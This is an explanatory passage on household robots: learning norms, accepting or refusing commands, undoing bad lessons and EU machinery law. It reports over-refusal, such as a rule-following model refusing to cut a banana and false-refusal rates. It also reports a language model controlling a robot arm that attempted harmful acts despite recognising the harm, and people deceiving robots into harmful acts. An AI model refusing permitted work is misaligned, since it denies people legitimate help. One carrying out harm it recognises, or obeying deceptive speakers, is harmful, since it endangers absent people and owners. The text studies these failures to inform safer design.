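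Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticised the proposal that robots should learn human values through inverse reinforcement learning. The reward function learned this way contains no explicit rule that the robot must ask the lodger first, even if the robot does ask. If the robot has learned something bad, the family can't find the norm responsible and remove it. Arnold and colleagues prefer a hybrid, in which the robot can learn but also has explicit norms that people can examine.

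Learned weights can look sensible and still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a robot has learned to give 3 points to each piece of paper in the bin and −40 to each complaint. If the chance of a complaint is p, throwing away a letter has an expected value of 3 − 40p, which is positive whenever p is below 7.5%. The robot would therefore throw away the lodger's letters while he was on holiday and unlikely to complain. A careful reader could work this out from two weights, but with thousands of weights, or a neural network in place of the sum, the family would probably discover the problem only after the letters were gone.

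Supporters of learned rewards can reply that written rules have gaps and conflicts too. When Sermanet and colleagues showed their system a banana and a knife, it rejected cutting the banana because of a rule to protect fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. One of their constitutions requires the robot to recycle materials whenever possible, and another requires it to respect other people's property. A household that combined the two would give its robot contradictory instructions for the envelope. A third rule requires consent before any action, so a robot that followed it literally would have to ask permission before handling each cup.

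Adding detail can close some of these gaps, but it makes the rules harder to inspect. The best constitution in the table is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. A version with 32 rules and 12,545 characters scored 82.3% on average, two points lower, so a family would lose little accuracy by using rules it could read in 15 minutes.

The more serious difficulty is that reading a rule doesn't show how the robot will apply it. Olson distinguishes explainability, a model's ability to give readable reasons for its output, from inspectability, people's ability to examine how the model actually produced it. Anyone can read the rule about fragile items, but nobody can read the process inside the network that classed a banana as fragile. Arnold and colleagues' objection to learned rewards therefore also applies to constitutions, though to a lesser degree, because the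 family can at least change the rule and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

A model may also identify a harm when asked about it, yet go ahead with the harmful action when controlling a robot. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a general-purpose model controlled a cheap robot arm in 15 trials of harmful tasks involving vitamins, a cat and a knife. It attempted the harmful action in every trial and completed it in four. When asked separately, the model named the harm in every answer, but it did so in only 20% of its first messages while controlling the arm. It reasoned for about as long in both cases. Once, it planned to make sure that no cats were near a plate of chocolate, but it did not follow through.

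Fifteen trials with one arm can't establish how often robots behave this way, and other models have done better. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), four of six language models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most of their 20 trials. Still, the 15 trials give reason to doubt that a high score on ASIMOV's written questions means safe behaviour in a kitchen. They also support using a separate check rather than just giving the acting model a constitution to read. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* likewise recommends several layers of protection because no single one is perfect.

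### Experiments that could change minds

Researchers should use teachers known to be unreliable to test robots that learn from social acceptance. They could have robots learn from groups in which 10%, 30% or 50% of the people lie, and find the point at which each robot adopts the false norms. They could also have a robot learn from people with a known prejudice. If the robot reliably acquired it, Rolf, Crook and Steil's position would need some standard besides acceptance to correct the prejudice. If feedback from people outside the group was enough to remove it, the case for fixed axioms would be weaker.

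People from several cultures, rather than the researchers who wrote the moral axioms, should decide which of the 34 cases are moral. If they disagreed about many cases, the system's correct answers would partly reflect its designers' opinions. The bad teachers should also be free to lie about facts. If the system still resisted them and could protect duties as well as prohibitions, critics would have less reason to call its protection narrow.

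Researchers could test constitutions by putting letters, leaflets and old receipts on real tables and counting what robots throw away. Some robots would have no constitution, some a short one, some a long one, and some an equally long list of irrelevant rules. If the irrelevant rules helped as much as the constitutions, the benefit would come from making the model stop and check, and the content of the rules would matter little.

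Resolving the dispute about inspection would require experiments with people as well as robots. Researchers could plant the same fault in a robot with a learned reward and in one with written norms, show people the contents of one or the other, and ask them to predict what the robot would do in 50 new situations and to repair the fault. Arnold and colleagues' argument implies that people who read the norms should predict better and repair the fault sooner. If they did no better than people who saw the reward, or than people who had only watched the robot at work, readable norms would lose much of their advantage.

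## Whose instructions a robot should accept and when it should refuse

A robot that has learned good norms still has to decide what to do when someone tells it to break one. A parent might point at the lodger's envelope and say, "Throw that away." A fully obedient robot would do it, but one that put its norm about property first would refuse. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many people find the idea of robots refusing orders provocative. They argue that nobody objects when a robot refuses because it lacks an ability, so the disagreement is about which other reasons justify refusal.

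### Five conditions for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts a command:

1. **Knowledge.** The robot knows how to do it.
2. **Capacity.** Its body is able to do it.
3. **Goal priority and timing.** It can do it now.
4. **Social role and obligation.** Its role obliges it to do this for this person.
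5. **Normative permissibility.** Doing it violates no norm.

A robot that can learn should not refuse a task just because it doesn't yet know how to do it. Briggs and Scheutz say it should also consider whether it could learn the task, from whom, and how long that would take.

They built a simple version of these checks into DIARC, the cognitive architecture in which a robot learned the word "handle". If φ is the result the speaker wants, the main rule is

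obl(robot, φ) ∧ ¬per(robot, ¬φ) → goal(robot, φ),

where ∧ means "and". The robot adopts φ as a goal if its role obliges it to bring φ about and it does not have permission to leave φ undone. It has that permission whenever φ might harm someone, including the robot itself. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do most things, but only an administrator can oblige it to pursue certain reserved goals.

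### A robot at the edge of a table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the checks with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to, and then the person told it to walk forward. The robot had a script for walking, its legs worked, it was not busy, the speaker had authority over it, and it had no information about any danger, so it accepted the goal and started its script for moving one metre. The script checked for a surface ahead with the robot's sonar and found none, so the attempt failed. The robot said that it could not walk forward because there was no support.

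When the person repeated the command, the robot had already stored the fact that there was no support ahead, and one of its rules classed walking forward without support as possibly harmful. The fifth condition therefore failed, so the robot refused without starting the script and said that walking was unsafe. The person replied, "I will catch you." The robot said "Okay" and walked at the next command.

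The rule about edges applies only if the robot knows of no exception. Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how the robot processed the promise, but presumably the robot stored it as an exception. Nothing in their account suggests that the robot checked whether the person intended to catch it or was close enough to do so.

A robot can be taught by telling it things because it believes what it hears, but this also makes it easy to deceive. For example, telling a robot that a danger has passed is helpful if true, but a liar can say the same thing to make it drive or walk off an edge. People have already persuaded robots controlled by language models to carry out harmful acts.

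One safeguard is to require more evidence when more is at stake. If an owner promises to catch the robot when it walks off an edge, the robot could first look for a pair of hands below. It should also consider who would suffer if the speaker were lying. An owner who breaks the promise damages their own robot, but a parent who falsely says "the lodger doesn't need that envelope" causes the lodger a loss, so the robot should check with the lodger.

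### From single commands to lasting lessons

A robot should be more careful about accepting a lesson than about obeying a single command, because a bad lesson does damage every time it applies. Suppose a parent tells the robot to throw away a catalogue that has arrived for the lodger because he doesn't want it, and there is a 5% chance that the parent is wrong. The penalty is 20 points for throwing away a catalogue the lodger wants and 2 points for asking him. The expected loss from obeying is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, so the robot should throw the catalogue away without asking. If the parent instead tells it to throw away all the lodger's catalogues, and ten arrive before he notices, the expected loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10 points, so the robot should ask him before it accepts the lesson.

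The robot also has to know whether the speaker may teach this lesson at all. Briggs and colleagues give three examples of robots that misunderstand roles or permissions:

- A stranger in the street says "Please follow me", and the robot does.
- A robot that should stay in the common area of a care home leaves to help one resident in their room.
- A contractor asks for one more plank for the floor, and the robot tears one off the neighbour's fence.

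The contractor had authority to ask for a plank, but not to give away the neighbour's. The same distinction applies to teaching.

### Who may teach a norm

The family could make one parent the administrator and let nobody else teach norms. This would protect the robot from pranks by children and visitors, but it would not protect the lodger, because the administrator could delete the rule about his letters. The alternative is to make a person's authority depend on what the lesson is about. A household might use these rules:

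- Anyone may tell the robot to stop, or forbid it to touch their own belongings.
- Only the person whose belongings a rule protects may relax it. The lodger may let the robot throw away his catalogues, but a parent may not do so for him.
- The parents decide shared matters, such as where the cups go. If they disagree, the robot keeps the existing rule and tells them both.
- Nobody may teach the robot to harm someone, which fixed moral axioms could help to enforce.

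Under these rules, a parent could overrule a child about where the toys belong, but could not overrule the lodger about his envelope. Some cases would remain difficult. A small child should not be able to waive a rule that protects them from hot pans. A prohibition can also do harm, for example if a confused grandparent forbids the robot to bring their medicine.

The robot would also have to identify who is speaking and who owns what. Tan and colleagues' robot Baxter accepted a man's claim that an object was his, and would presumably have accepted a false claim too.

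Households also differ in who has a say in which decisions. Briggs and colleagues note that norms and their relative importance vary between cultures. They suggest that robots may need to represent relationships as well as norms, including which actions count as benevolent for someone in a given role. They draw on Confucian role ethics, which starts from people's roles and relationships rather than separate individuals.

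### When harmless lessons add up to harm

Suppose one parent teaches the robot to put any post left on the kitchen table into a box in the hall. The other parent keeps old newspapers in that box, and teaches the robot to carry it to the kerb on Thursdays for the recycling lorry. Each lesson is harmless on its own, but together they send the lodger's letters to be recycled, which neither parent wants.

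Checking each step against the norms would miss this, because the robot never throws anything away itself. The robot would have to simulate the whole sequence, including what the lorry does, and check the result. Briggs and colleagues mention systems that simulate other agents' actions to anticipate indirect harm. The norm also has to refer to the result, "the lodger loses his letter", and not only to throwing something away.

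The robot cannot test every combination of lessons in advance. Adding one lesson to 40 existing ones creates 40 new pairs and 780 new groups of three. The robot could check the new lesson only against those that involve the same objects or places, such as the box in the hall, and then check the complete plan before carrying it out.

### How to word a refusal

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams tested whether a refusal should be harsher when the request is worse. They showed 58 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students to play the board game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responded either with a disapproving question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke that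 called the request wrong. Each participant watched all four combinations of request and response.

They rated the robot's harshness from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning appropriate. The researchers report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors, which are how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. In the table, the factor beside "about right" is the evidence that the average rating matched 50, and the factors beside the other results are the evidence that it differed from 50.

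| Request | Response | Result | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right | 1.4 |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | About 89,000 |
| Wallet | Question | Not harsh enough | 2.7 |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right | 3.0 |

Only the rebuke for the hint gave a clear result, since a Bayes factor of 3 or less is weak evidence. It was also the only combination that clearly made people like the robot less. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot in doubt should choose the milder response. But they measured what people thought of the robot, not whether either response would have stopped the student from asking again.

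Briggs and colleagues add that the robot should consider whether the speaker knew that the request broke a norm, and how certain it is that the norm applies. A parent who points at the envelope may not have noticed the handwriting. By saying "I think that belongs to the lodger", the robot can inform the parent without accusing them.

### Questions that weaken a norm

A robot that asks a question instead of refusing can seem willing to go ahead. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with 58 people in two groups of 29. Everyone first watched a video that presented the computers in a laboratory as important equipment. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock one over. Most thought it impermissible.

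In the next video, one group saw a person tell the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether to knock over the one on the left or the one on the right. The other group saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Both groups then rated again how permissible it was to knock over a computer. The ratings rose more in the first group, by about one standard deviation, with a Bayes factor of 310 in favour of a difference between the groups. People in the first group also became more likely to think that the robot considered it permissible.

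The robot's question may not have caused all of this change. The first group also heard a person give the order, and the order alone could have made the action seem more acceptable, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge. A better comparison would show both groups the same order and have the robot refuse in one of the videos. Participants also gave their ratings right after a short video, so the ratings don't show whether the effect lasts or changes what people do.

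Still, the robot's design can cause the problem. DIARC asked for clarification as soon as it noticed that a command was ambiguous, before considering whether any interpretation was permissible. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) presents a version that checks whether each interpretation is morally permissible before it responds. The paper reports that, in an experiment with people, this reduced both the weakening of the norm and the false impression of the robot's intentions.

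If a parent says "Throw away the letter" and both letters on the table belong to the lodger, the robot should refuse instead of asking which one. If one of the letters belongs to the parent, the robot can ask whether the parent means that one. A robot that is unsure what a person wants has good reason to ask, but it should ask only about actions it would be willing to carry out.

### The case for obedience

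An obedient robot is easier to predict than one that can refuse orders. If a robot's refusals depend on norms it has learned from several people, nobody may know beforehand what it will do. Obedience also keeps responsibility clear. If a parent orders an obedient robot to throw away a letter, the parent is to blame. If the robot decides which orders to follow, the parent can more easily blame the robot or its manufacturer.

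The robot will also refuse harmless commands by mistake. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, and the robot refuses 95% of harmful commands and 2% of harmless ones. In 1,000 commands, it will refuse about one harmful command and 20 harmless ones. About 95% of its refusals will be mistakes, and the family may learn to ignore them or switch the check off. A constitution can cause such mistakes, as when one stopped Google DeepMind's model from cutting a banana.

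### The case for refusal

A person who gives a harmful order may be mistaken or malicious. Briggs and colleagues imagine someone telling a robot to walk off a cliff. An objection alerts a speaker who has made a mistake, and a refusal protects the robot's owner from a malicious one. Similarly, refusing to throw away the envelope protects the lodger, who is not there to object. A refusal can also start a conversation in which the person explains why the action is safe or chooses another way of doing it.

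There is some evidence that people heed a robot's protests. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, people told a Nao robot to knock over towers of soda cans, one of which it had apparently just built. The robot protested when they chose that tower, and eventually showed signs of distress. It obeyed after three repeated requests. Of the people who chose that tower while others were still standing, nearly all responded to the protest by switching to another. Many returned to it later, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had gone through all its protests.

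A hidden person controlled the robot, so the experiments do not show that a robot can judge when to object. There was also no moral reason to spare the cans. If people give way to a protest about a tower of cans, they may also give way to a mistaken refusal, so the robot's accuracy matters more.

The case for refusal is strongest when the harm would be serious, hard to reverse, or suffered by someone who is absent. In other cases, the robot can state its doubts and obey. Refusing should normally mean only that the robot does not act, so that responsibility stays with people. If a parent tells it to throw away an envelope and it refuses, it should leave the envelope on the table instead of hiding it, so that the parent can still throw it away and answer for it. The robot should also refuse openly. Briggs and colleagues warn against pretending to accept a command and then not carrying it out,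 because this would mislead people about the robot and they might stop trusting it when they found out.

### Taking a lesson back

Some bad lessons will get past any check, so people need a way to remove them. This requires a record of who taught the robot each lesson, when, and in what words, and of which other rules the robot derived from it.

A robot needs to remove a bad lesson, not just add a correction to it. Suppose the robot has asked whether it may throw away handwritten paper, and has updated its interval for "permitted" with Sarathy and colleagues' weighted average. The parent and the lodger said no and the child said yes, which gave [0.2, 0.71]. The child then admits to joking and says no. If the robot treats this as a fourth answer, the interval becomes [0.16, 0.57]. If it deletes the joke and recalculates from the remaining answers, the interval becomes [0, 0.51], with no support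 left for "permitted". The robot can recalculate this way only if it has kept the separate answers.

The robot also has to withdraw any rule that depended on the joke, unless it has other evidence for that rule. To undo a change to a procedure, it needs the earlier version. DIARC, as Frasca and colleagues describe it, overwrites a script when only the steps change, so it could not restore the earlier one. The record also reduces privacy, because it contains what everyone in the house has said to the robot.

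Removing a lesson from a neural network is harder because no single part of the network stores it. Engineers can return to a copy saved before the lesson and repeat the later lessons, or retrain the network without the bad recordings. Either method could change other behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that extra training made robot policies worse at tasks they could already do.

The robot needs testing after any retraining. The tests should include the situation in which it learned the bad lesson, similar situations, and tasks and prohibitions that the retraining should not have changed. Rare failures take many tests to find. If the robot fails in 1% of situations, 300 randomly chosen tests will miss the problem about 5% of the time. A household can't run that many, so the manufacturer would have to run most of them in simulation.

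### European law on machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) covers risks from new digital technologies, including machines that learn new actions. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) adds that there will be no transition period.

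Under the regulation, an independent body must assess parts and built-in systems that have "self-evolving behaviour", use machine learning and perform a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Gowling WLG says that machines with such behaviour must stay within defined limits however it evolves. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the agricultural machinery industry, adds that the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the machine's behaviour after sale, and that software with a safety function must store data about each decision it takes. This log would help investigators after an accident, but it does not record who taught the machine what.

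The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. As the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, the term could cover only machines that keep learning after sale, or also machines that finished learning beforehand. Either reading seems to include a robot that learns a safety function from its owners.

Under European Union rules, someone who substantially modifies a machine must have its conformity assessed again. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a danger, and it calls for significant new protective measures. Ordinary teaching probably doesn't count if the manufacturer designed the robot for it, in which case the manufacturer should have considered the risks of that teaching before selling the robot.

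The family's robot might fall outside the regulation, which excludes most household appliances for domestic use. Other European laws on electrical and radio equipment cover those appliances. It isn't clear whether a robot that clears tables counts as a household appliance.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The new text, quoted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, obliges the European Commission to add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may follow standards developed under the AI Act.

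Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a gap, because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent obligations on matters such as data governance, bias and quality management. EUROGIP replies in part that the essential health and safety requirements still apply in full, but agrees that much depends on what the Commission writes. The provisions on self-evolving behaviour will also apply from January 2027. These mainly cover physical safety, however, so a robot that learns when to stop for a person will face stricter checks than one that learns whose letters it may throw away.
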